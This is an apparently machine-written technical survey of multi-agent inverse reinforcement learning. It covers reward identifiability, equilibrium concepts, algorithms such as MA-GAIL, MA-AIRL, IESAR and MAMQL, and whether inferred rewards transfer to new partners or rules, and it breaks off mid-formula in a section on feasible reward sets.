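# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning and whether inferred rewards carry over to new interactions

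## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what changes with several agents

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the observed agent is pursuing that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who inferred utilities from choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for the machine-learning version.

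Multi-agent IRL infers the rewards of several agents at once from their behavior, such as drivers at a junction or bidders in an auction. Each agent's actions depend partly on what it wants and partly on what the others are doing, and an observer sees only the actions, not how much each influence contributed.

### One agent and its reward

The usual model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. A robot in a building with two rooms illustrates its parts. The *state* is the room the robot is in. At each step the robot takes an *action*, "left" or "right", which takes it to that room. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, which in this example are all 0 or 1. The *reward* is a number for each step, here 1 if the robot begins the step in the right-hand room, where the parcels are, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule giving the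 probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the *return* is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, always choosing "right" is the best policy, with a return of 10 if the robot starts in the right-hand room and 9 if it starts in the left-hand one.

Suppose the observer can't see the reward and has only *demonstrations*, the recorded states and actions, which show a robot that always chooses "right". The true reward explains this behavior, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then optimal. Adding 5 to every reward raises every return by 50, so the robot's choices stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change its choices either.

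A less obvious family of alternatives comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so the returns of all paths from the same start change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case where Φ is the same in every state. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition to the reward can change the optimal policy under some dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these changes in terms of returns. Shaping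 shifts the return, and positive scaling multiplies it by a positive constant.

For the robot, let Φ be 10 in the right-hand room and 9 in the left-hand one.

| Room | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "left" | 0 | −0.9 |
| Left | "right" | 0 | 0 |
| Right | "left" | 1 | −0.9 |
| Right | "right" | 1 | 0 |

The original reward depends only on where the robot is, while the shaped one depends only on which command the robot gives. Both lead to exactly the same behaviour, though few people would describe them as the same goal.

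### What maximum entropy settles

Real demonstrators are not perfectly consistent, and an exact-optimality model has trouble with any slip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a probability for every path ζ the agent might take:

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

Here R(ζ) is the reward summed along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the recorded paths most probable. This form of the model suits deterministic dynamics. For stochastic dynamics, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a variant in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising its actions.

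Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is named for how it breaks ties. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrations on the features that the reward depends on, and the method chooses the most random one. This determines the predicted behaviour but leaves some ambiguity in the reward. Zero reward is ruled out because it would make all paths equally likely, and the reward's scale now matters because larger rewards mean fewer mistakes. But for these noisy agents, with fixed dynamics and discount factor, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang (2026) sets out this theorem, which goes back to work in econometrics, in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*.

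Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, one per state, however long the observer watches. In the robot example, the observer has to find four rewards from two observed probabilities.

Economists often resolve this ambiguity by assuming some of the rewards. Kang notes that in a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the analyst fixes the payoff of replacement in advance. Once one action in every state has a known reward, the other rewards can be inferred, but the demonstrations cannot be used to check whether the assumed values were right. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, besides the ambiguity from shaping, the reward is undetermined for any state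 and action that the agent never visits.

### Why not just copy the policy

Copying an agent's behavior is easier than inferring its rewards. An imitator counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and acts with the same frequencies, without inferring the agent's goals. This is probably enough if the future resembles the demonstrations.

But suppose an electrician crosses two wires, so that the command "left" now sends the robot to the right-hand room. The copied policy still chooses "right", and the robot ends up in the room with no parcels. Someone who has the original reward can optimise it again under the new wiring and get the correct answer, "left". Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe a common practical case in which the demonstrations come from a simulator but the robot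 must work in the real world. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so forecasting models built on the old rules will mispredict.

Ziebart and colleagues inferred drivers' preferences from taxi trips, where the route to be planned changed each time. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and inferred one set of costs for 22 features of a route, such as road type, speed, lanes and turns. These costs apply to any destination, whereas a policy copied from trips to the airport is little help in driving to a stadium. On trips held back from the fitting, the most likely route under the inferred costs, given the start and destination, shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by road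 speed. Reusing the reward gave a real but modest gain, and the change between trips was mild, since the road map stayed the same and the model did not include other drivers.

The crossed wires also show why the ambiguity matters. Under the new wiring, a robot optimising the shaped reward from the table is still penalised for the command "left", so it chooses "right" for ever and does no better than the copy. Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as Φ(s′) refers to the state that actually comes next, but the table lists rewards only by room and command, so its values assume the old wiring. Lazzati and Metelli note that, in general, rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new setting. IRL therefore has an advantage over copying only to the extent that it finds a reward that still produces the intended behaviour there.

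### Several agents

A *Markov game* extends the model to several agents. They all act at once, their joint action affects the next state, and each agent i has its own reward Rᵢ, which may depend on everyone's actions.

Now suppose there is a second robot in the building, and both choose a room at every step. A robot that goes to the right-hand room alone earns 1. If both go there, they get in each other's way and earn 0.2 each. The left-hand room now has a few parcels too, worth 0.4 to any robot that goes there, whether or not the other does. A robot's best policy now depends on the other robot's behavior, because the right-hand room is the better choice only if the other robot stays away often enough.

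Game theorists therefore look for equilibria. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. One robot going right and the other left is an equilibrium, because the robot going right would drop from 1 to 0.4 by switching, and the other from 0.4 to 0.2. Swapping the robots' directions gives a second equilibrium, and in a third, each robot goes right 75% of the time.

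*Regret* measures the distance from equilibrium. It is the most that any agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

Regret(π) = maxᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

Vᵢ is agent i's expected return, and the subscript −i means "everyone except i". Either robot could gain 0.2 per step by switching if both always go right, and 0.6 if both always go left. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) calls the same quantity the Nash gap and uses it to judge policies recovered by inference.

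Nash equilibrium leaves no room for mistakes, which is awkward for anyone working from recorded behaviour. A *quantal response equilibrium* is a set of policies in which every agent chooses better actions more often, but not always, given how the others behave. In its logit form,

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(λQᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(λQᵢ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all of agent i's actions b, and Qᵢ is the expected return from an action when the others draw theirs from their own policies. The number λ stands for precision. At λ = 0 the robots choose at random. At λ = 5 there is an equilibrium in which each goes right about 62% of the time, and as λ grows the symmetric solution approaches the 75% of the Nash equilibrium. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula slightly differently, with the other agents' actions given and not averaged over,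 and build their method on a relative of this equilibrium.

The ambiguities of single-agent inverse reinforcement learning all remain when there are several agents. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that if every payoff is zero, any set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential shaping, with a separate potential for each agent, leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged. Games also add new ambiguities, since one game can have several equilibria with quite different payoffs.

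### The one-agent problem inside a game

If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent i might as well be alone in a slightly odd environment. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this environment the induced Markov decision process. Its reward and dynamics are averages over what the others do:

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

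T̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. If a heavy door opens only when two robots push, and one robot pushes 70% of the time, then in the other robot's induced problem the door opens on 70% of attempts. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each policy is optimal in its own induced problem. This equivalence lets researchers apply one-agent IRL to games.

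The averaged reward depends on the partner's habits, so it can be wrong for a new partner. Suppose the second robot goes right 90% of the time. For the first robot, going right is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 on average and going left is worth 0.4, so it goes left. An observer who infers the averaged reward will conclude that left is better, which is correct for this partner. Now replace the second robot with one that always goes left. Going right becomes worth 1, but the averaged reward for it is still 0.28, so the first robot would still go left if it followed that reward.

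### What can change after the demonstrations

*Transfer* means using a reward inferred in one setting to predict or produce behaviour in another. In a game, the new setting can differ from the original in several distinct ways, and successful transfer across one kind of difference is only weak evidence of transfer across the others.

When an agent faces new partners or rivals, the game's actions, dynamics and rewards stay the same, but the other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, change. An inferred reward still applies if it captures how payoffs depend on the others' actions, including actions that the old partners seldom took.

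A reward function that takes two robots' actions as input is undefined for three robots, however accurately it was inferred. The analyst has to choose a form that extends to more robots, such as a payoff that depends on how many others are in the room, but data from two robots include no observations of three together.

A change in dynamics has the same effect as in the crossed-wires example, except that the other agents also notice the change and adapt to it. A forecast therefore requires finding a new equilibrium for the whole group. If there are several equilibria, as with the two robots, even a perfectly known reward does not determine which one the agents will reach.

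New payment or scoring rules change the reward, and part of it carries over only if the analyst can separate what the agent values from how the rules turn actions into payoffs. A bidder who values a painting at 100 and must pay whatever she bids will bid less than 100. If the rules change so that the winner pays the second-highest bid, her best bid is 100. Her valuation carries over to the new auction, but her old bids and payoffs do not. *DIML* (2026) treats the shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs as the unknown, rather than each agent's private reward.

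## How algorithms infer a reward for each agent

An algorithm for multi-agent IRL needs a rule that links rewards to behaviour, such as Nash equilibrium, and a way to search for rewards under which that rule produces the demonstrations. The earliest methods express the rule as a list of inequalities and use standard optimisation software for the search, which works for small games where the observer can list every state. Later methods use neural networks, and most need a simulator to try out candidate policies.

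### Inequalities for small games

In 2010, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues avoided equilibria in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by assuming that a central controller picks everyone's actions to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. Their agents were four simulated traffic signals. Each signal has four settings, and its state is the density of traffic (low, medium or high) waiting for each setting, which makes 3⁴ = 81 states. The controller's choice is optimal if no other action has a higher value, and for given weights these conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards. Setting every reward to zero also satisfies them, so the method chooses rewards that maximise the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next-best one, minus a penalty for large rewards.

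The four signals have about 43 million joint states, far too many for one program, so Natarajan and colleagues solved a separate program for each signal. The inference therefore does not represent how one signal responds to another.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) brought game theory to the problem in *Computational Rationalization*, which studied games played only once. Each outcome has known features for each player, such as the travel time and toll on a route, and a player's payoff is the sum of these features multiplied by unknown weights w. Players may coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light, so rational play is defined as a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no player gains by departing from the action the signal recommends.

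As the observer doesn't know w, Waugh and colleagues require the predicted behaviour σ̂ to have no more regret than the demonstrated behaviour σ whatever the weights are:

Regret(σ̂, w) ≤ Regret(σ, w) for every w

They call this *strong rationality* and prove that it is equivalent to a set of linear constraints. Many distributions over joint actions usually satisfy the constraints, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, and solving for it also yields the utility weights. The method can also predict play in a new game with the same features, by requiring low regret there wherever the demonstrations had low regret in the old game, with some slack. This assumes that people who do well by their own preferences under one set of rules will also do well under another.

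*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) covers games with several steps and two players whose rewards always add up to zero. It assumes that both play minimax policies, meaning that each player maximises the return it can guarantee against the worst the other can do, and that the observer sees the complete policies, with the exact probability of every action in every state. Once the policies are fixed, each expected return is a linear function of the rewards, so the condition that neither player can gain by deviating becomes a linear inequality again. Among the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, the method picks the most probable under a Gaussian prior, which is a convex problem with a single best answer. The result depends heavily on the prior. In a simplified soccer game, an agent using rewards inferred with the weakest priors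 tested had no chance of winning.

Zero-sum games are convenient because all their equilibria have the same value. Without that property the observer has to say which kind of equilibrium the players are in. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give five versions of their method for two players:

- a cooperative strategy that maximises the players' total return
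- an adversarial equilibrium, in which one player's success is generally the other's failure
- a coordination equilibrium, in which each player gets its own best result by coordinating
- the correlated equilibrium with the highest total return
- the Nash equilibrium with the highest total return

The cooperative, adversarial and coordination versions use linear conditions under which the observed play is the only solution of its kind, and then apply the Bayesian method from the zero-sum case. The other two versions have no such conditions, so they use a linear program to search for large rewards that make the observed play an equilibrium with a total return close to a cooperative benchmark.

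Lin and colleagues note that the players' actions don't reveal which version applies. In the Stag Hunt, their example of a coordination game, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. A hunter who goes for stag alone gets nothing, while the other still gets 1 for the hare. Both hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, but an observer who sees it and assumes a coordination equilibrium will wrongly infer that both hunters like hare best.

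These methods use tables that store a separate number for every state and combination of actions. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Wang and Klabjan, 2018) replaced the tables with neural networks for zero-sum games and allowed the demonstrators to make mistakes. Its algorithm compares the demonstrators with Nash equilibrium strategies under a candidate reward, so it has to find equilibria while searching for the reward. In games that aren't zero-sum, equilibria are harder to find and there may be several.

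### Why a perfect imitation can leave no reward

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) avoid solving the game at every step in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, MA-GAIL, extends the one-agent method GAIL and is structured like a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces imitations and another, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish them from real examples.

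MA-GAIL has one discriminator per agent. Dᵢ(s, aᵢ) is a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 for demonstrated actions and towards 0 for the learner's. In this labelling, which is the reverse of the one that Song and colleagues print, the objective is

min over π, max over D of Σᵢ { E_demo[log Dᵢ(s, aᵢ)] + E_π[log(1 − Dᵢ(s, aᵢ))] }

In each round, the algorithm first runs the current policies together in a simulator. It then updates the discriminators on the new trajectories and the demonstrations. Finally, it improves each policy by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for actions that the discriminator rates as more likely to come from the demonstrations.

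Song and colleagues start from Nash equilibrium and look for rewards under which the demonstrators earn as much as possible compared with what each could get by changing its policy alone. They prove that learning from these rewards amounts to matching how often the demonstrators visit each state and take each action, but they have to assume that the inferred rewards have only one equilibrium. Their theory pairs each learner with the demonstrators, but the algorithm has only recordings of them, so it pairs the learners with one another. Without the bonus for randomness, both pairings have the same solution, the demonstrated policies.

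An analyst who knows how the agents' rewards are related can build that into the algorithm. If all agents share a goal, the discriminators can share a reward, and a separate version handles two agents with opposite rewards. The general version doesn't need this knowledge and scores each agent only on its own observations and actions. It therefore can't reward a robot for going right only when another robot goes left, unless the first robot's observations reveal the other's choice.

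MA-GAIL is a good way to get policies but a poor way to get rewards. If ρ_demo and ρ_π are the frequencies with which the demonstrators and the learner visit a state and take an action, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_demo(s, a) / (ρ_demo(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

When imitation in MA-GAIL is perfect, the discriminators output one half everywhere. A constant reward is no more useful than a reward of zero, so the final discriminators contain no information about the agents' goals. Yu and colleagues point this out and designed their own method, MA-AIRL, to avoid the problem.

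### MA-AIRL: a discriminator with a reward inside

In MA-AIRL the discriminator has a fixed form:

Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / [exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)]

Here a is the joint action, qᵢ is agent i's current policy, and fᵢ is the part the algorithm learns. The policy in turn maximises the expected value of fᵢ(s, a) − log qᵢ(aᵢ | s), which rewards it for high fᵢ and for randomness. Training still ends with every output at one half, but the formula then gives fᵢ = log qᵢ, so fᵢ is not constant but higher for the actions the agent prefers.

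That isn't yet the reward. Yu and colleagues explain that f ends up close to the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average prospects in that state. For the single robot with the parcels, the advantages are exactly the shaped rewards in the earlier table, which failed under the new wiring. MA-AIRL therefore splits f in two:

fᵢ(s, a, s′) = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

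The function h is meant to absorb potential shaping, and the algorithm returns g as the reward. In the one-agent version of the method, g and h recover the true reward and value function up to a constant under suitable assumptions. Splitting f into g and h can't guarantee this by itself, because g takes the action as an input. In a deterministic environment, g could equal all of f while h stays at zero, and the discriminator would fit equally well.

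The link between f and a reward also depends on a model of how noisy agents behave in a game. Yu and colleagues define one that they call *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. In a one-shot game, imagine that the agents revise their actions in turn. Agent i looks at the others' current actions and redraws its own with probability

Pᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) = exp(λrᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λrᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ))

where the sum runs over all of its actions b. Then the next agent does the same, and so on for ever. The equilibrium is the distribution over joint actions that this process settles into. For a game with several steps, the definition works backwards from the last step and replaces r with the expected return, including a bonus for randomness.

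The result differs from quantal response equilibrium. With λ = 5, each of the two robots goes right about 95% of the time if the other is on the left, and 27% if the other is on the right. In the long run, exactly one robot is on the right in about 83% of draws. In the quantal response equilibrium with the same λ, where the robots choose independently, this happens 47% of the time. Robots that actually move at the same time can't see each other's current move, so they could only reach 83% with a shared signal.

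There is no formula for the long-run distribution in general, so MA-AIRL doesn't maximise the probability of the demonstrated joint actions directly. It maximises the *pseudolikelihood*, which multiplies together the probability of each agent's action given what the others did:

Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s), summed over demonstrations, time steps and agents

Each term has the exponential form above. Yu and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution that approaches the full-likelihood solution as the number of demonstrations grows. The theorem applies if the demonstrations come from an equilibrium of this kind, and they assume throughout that this equilibrium is unique.

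The algorithm still can't compute the normalising constant exactly, because it sums over all possible trajectories, so it estimates the constant by sampling from the policies qᵢ. Sampling requires a simulator, which the algorithm can treat as a black box. Each qᵢ chooses its action from the state alone, so in a one-shot game the learned policies couldn't reproduce the robots' 83%, even though the equilibrium concept allows it.

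Another difference between the derivation and the printed algorithm matters more for transfer. In the derivation, the reward takes the joint action as an input, so it can be lower for the right-hand room when that room is crowded, but in the printed algorithm, g takes only the state and the agent's own action. The implementation therefore determines whether a given MA-AIRL reward can depend on the other agents' current actions.

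### Solving the game one agent at a time

Fu and colleagues break the problem up into one induced Markov decision process per agent. Their method has the name IESAR, for inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction, and it needs few steps:

1. In a Markov game, estimate every agent's policy from the demonstrations, for example by copying the frequencies of its actions. A one-shot game doesn't need this step.
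2. Take one agent and hold all the others at their demonstrated policies.
3. Infer that agent's reward with a one-agent IRL method.
4. Repeat for each of the N agents.

No step solves for an equilibrium, and the game may have more than one. The one-agent method must be *ε-utility matching*, meaning that under every reward in the chosen class, a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward earns within ε of what the demonstrated policy earns. This requirement rules out an inferred reward of zero.

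For Markov games, Fu and colleagues prove that the demonstrations have a regret of at most ε under the inferred rewards. This guarantees that the rewards explain the data, but not that agents that learn from the rewards will behave well together.

For one-shot games they come closer to that, proving that the agents' learned policies have at most 2Nε more regret than the demonstrations under any rewards in the class, including the true ones. So if the demonstrators were within δ of a Nash equilibrium, the learners are within 2Nε + δ of one. For this result, the reward class must contain the average of any possible payoff over any behaviour of the other players.

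The proof replaces demonstrated policies with learned ones, one player at a time, and each replacement changes a player's payoff by at most ε. In a one-shot game, a new policy for player 2 changes only the average payoffs that player 1 faces. In a Markov game, it also changes which states player 1's actions lead to, so matching utilities in the old environment doesn't guarantee that they match in the new one. The theorem would still hold in games where players can't influence each other's dynamics, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that few Markov games meet this condition. Their method nevertheless produced low-regret behaviour in a simulated chase.

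Estimating the other agents' policies adds a further error. Suppose that in every state the estimated probability of any set of actions is off by at most c, and that no reward exceeds r_max. Then the bound on utility matching grows from ε to

ε + 2 · r_max · N · c / (1 − γ)²

The added term is proportional to the number of players and rises steeply as γ approaches 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10. An estimation error of one percentage point (c = 0.01) adds 4 to the bound for two players and 10 for five, so with five players the bound excludes no possible value. Typical errors may be much smaller than this worst case, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for large groups observed over long periods.

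IESAR assumes rational players near a Nash equilibrium. In a Markov game it also needs a simulator or a model of the dynamics, because the one-agent step has to try out policies against the estimated partners. The rewards it infers don't depend on the other agents' actions. For a one-shot game, Fu and colleagues compare this to extracting one row of the payoff table, or a mixture of rows, corresponding to what the opponents happened to play. The two-robot example used this kind of averaged reward, which failed with a new partner. As a remedy, they restrict the reward class until the behaviour determines the reward, and they test this in auctions.

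### Averaging over the others while learning

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, also average over the other agents, but they update the average as all the policies improve together. In their method, MAMQL, each agent has a *critic*, a network that estimates the expected return of the agent's own action:

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)], with a₋ᵢ drawn from the others' current policies

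Applying the quantal response formula to Q̄ᵢ then gives the agent's policy. The algorithm has no discriminator or separate policy network, so it avoids training two networks against each other, as MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL do.

A critic already implies a reward. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so subtracting the future part leaves the average reward:

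R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)]

With λ = 1, Vᵢ(s) is the logarithm of Σ exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, b)) over the agent's actions b. The algorithm trains the critic by minimising a loss from a one-agent method called IQ-Learn:

(1 − γ)E[Vᵢ(s₀)] − E_demo[φ(R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ))], where φ(x) = x − x²/4

Minimising this objective raises the implied reward of demonstrated actions. The squared term in φ stops that reward from growing without limit, and the value of the starting state s₀ limits the returns of all other actions.

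MAMQL then fits a separate reward function Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) whose average over the other agents' actions must equal R̄ᵢ. This reward can depend on what the others do, but the critic provides little information about how. With n agents and k actions each, Rᵢ has kⁿ unknown values in each state and only k equations to satisfy. In the earlier example, where the robot's partner goes right 90% of the time, going right is worth 0.28 on average. This fits the true payoffs of 1 for going right alone and 0.2 for going right together. It fits payoffs of 0.1 alone and 0.3 together equally well, but those would describe a robot that prefers to go right with its partner. The solution selected depends on a regularisation term in the fit.

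Haynam and colleagues note that the critic's loss can work with recorded data alone, but they got better performance by adding fresh runs of the current policies, so in practice the method uses a simulator. It also requires a discrete set of actions. Computing the expected value of the next state exactly would mean going through all kⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the other agents' actions, so they use the recorded next state instead. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but expect the recorded actions to become likely under the learned policies as training goes on.

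### Learning from recordings alone

Researchers who film animals usually have no simulator of the animals' behaviour, and the movement they record is continuous. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed multi-agent unilateral inverse temporal difference learning (*MA-UITD*) for such data. It uses only a fixed set of joint trajectories and accepts continuous or discrete actions.

The method assumes that reward comes from the state in which an agent arrives:

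rᵢ(s′) = Φ(s′) · wᵢ

Φ is a list of features that a network learns for all agents together, and wᵢ contains the weights that agent i gives them. If one feature measured closeness to food and another closeness to a partner, wᵢ would describe how much animal i cares about each.

To choose an action, the agent needs to know which features it will lead to over time. Zhang and colleagues represent this with *belief-conditioned successor features*:

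Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The expectation starts from state s and action aᵢ and averages over what agent i believes the others will do. Multiplying Ψ̄ᵢ by wᵢ gives the action's expected return, and under the quantal response formula the agent is more likely to choose actions with higher returns. In principle, the belief could come from an equilibrium or from a model of agents who think only a few steps ahead. For learning, the method assumes that each agent's belief matches what the others actually did, so it can use their recorded actions as samples instead of modeling them separately.

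Training alternates between two losses. The *contrastive loss* compares the return q⁺ = Ψ̄ᵢ · wᵢ of the action that the agent took with the returns qₖ of K alternatives:

−log [ exp(q⁺/τ) / (exp(q⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(qₖ/τ)) ]

The temperature τ sets how noisy the agent's choices are. When actions are continuous, the method uses a comparison because the integral over all actions is usually intractable. When actions are discrete, it compares the chosen action with every possible one.

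For continuous actions, the alternatives are the agent's own actions at other moments in the recordings. The contrastive loss is therefore smallest when an action's score reflects how much more often the agent takes it in this state than overall, whereas in the quantal response formula the score reflects only how often the agent takes it in this state. The two agree only if the agent uses all its actions about equally often, so an animal's general habits of movement could distort the inferred reward.

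The *temporal-difference loss* ties the successor features to the reward features:

‖ Ψ̄ᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) − [Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γΨ̄ᵢ(sₜ₊₁, aᵢ,ₜ₊₁)] ‖²

The features an agent expects from now on should equal those of the next state plus the discounted features expected after that. The loss that penalizes deviations from this equality can be computed from two consecutive recorded steps, so the method needs neither the dynamics nor a simulator. Without this loss, Ψ̄ᵢ could fit the agent's choices with values unrelated to Φ, and Φ(s′) · wᵢ would not be meaningful as a reward.

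Zhang and colleagues look for one reward that is compatible with the behaviour, without claiming that it is the unique true one. This reward can't depend directly on the other agents' actions, but it can depend on the joint state, which includes every agent's position. For the two robots, a low reward for arriving in the right-hand room together would represent the crowding. The reward can also reflect an action if the state records it, as in a prisoner's dilemma where the resulting state lists both players' moves.

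With a new partner, the analyst would have to learn the successor features again, because they contain the old partner's habits. The reward Φ(s′) · wᵢ doesn't contain those habits explicitly and could in principle stay the same. But its values are reliable only for joint states that the recordings cover. Zhang and colleagues warn that its values for other states depend largely on the regularisation and on how the network happens to extrapolate.

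## Proofs about what observed behaviour leaves undetermined

In a game, an agent's reward can differ for each combination of all the agents' actions. Agents at an equilibrium may use only one of those combinations, so an observer learns little about the rewards for the others. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, and later work proves general theorems that extend their example.

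### One equilibrium of Chicken

Two drivers approach an intersection, and each either swerves or goes straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they crash and get −10 each. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
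| Player 1 goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and in the third each goes straight 10% of the time. Fu and colleagues gave their method, IESAR, a single equilibrium, in which player 1 always swerves and player 2 always goes straight. It learned these rewards, which, as always with IESAR, don't depend on the other player's action:

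| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| Player 1 goes straight | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

Agents that optimise these rewards reproduce the demonstrations exactly, with zero regret, but the learned game no longer contains the conflict between the drivers. In the true game, player 1 gives way only to avoid a crash and would rather be in player 2's position. In the learned game, both players get their best possible payoff, and Fu and colleagues describe it as cooperative.

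The exact reward values mean little. IESAR searches for rewards under which the best policy earns no more than the demonstrated one, and any reward that ranks player 1's swerving above going straight meets this condition. The optimiser and a constraint on the total size of the rewards determine the magnitudes.

If player 2 is replaced with a driver who always swerves, player 1 should go straight and get a true reward of 1. But the learned reward is still 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, so player 1 swerves and gets a true reward of 0.

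A more flexible reward class wouldn't help by itself. Player 1 has four payoffs in Chicken, and the demonstrations only let us compare two of them, those for swerving and going straight when player 2 goes straight. Player 1's payoffs when player 2 swerves could take any values, and the observed behaviour would still be an equilibrium. IESAR copies the first two payoffs to fill in the others, but another method could choose different values with equal justification.

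Fu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *player-agnostic rationality*. An inferred reward Rᵢ meets it if, for every agent i and all possible policies π₋ᵢ of the others, its best achievable value is within ε of the best value under the true reward Rᵢ*:

| max over πᵢ of Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max over πᵢ of Rᵢ*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | < ε

The Chicken reward fails because, against a driver who always swerves, the best value is 1 under the true reward and 0.255 under the learned one. But the formula compares values and not actions, so it rejects a reward that differs from the true one only by a large added constant, which would never change a choice, and accepts one that swaps the payoffs of player 1's two actions. It therefore needs a separate check that the best actions under the learned reward are the right ones.

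### The feasible reward set

Freihaut and Ramponi study all the rewards that fit an observed equilibrium, not just the one a particular algorithm returns. Their *feasible reward set* for a set of policies π contains every reward under which π is a Nash equilibrium from every starting state.

If each agent always takes the same action in a given state, a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

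Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Aᵢ(s, a)

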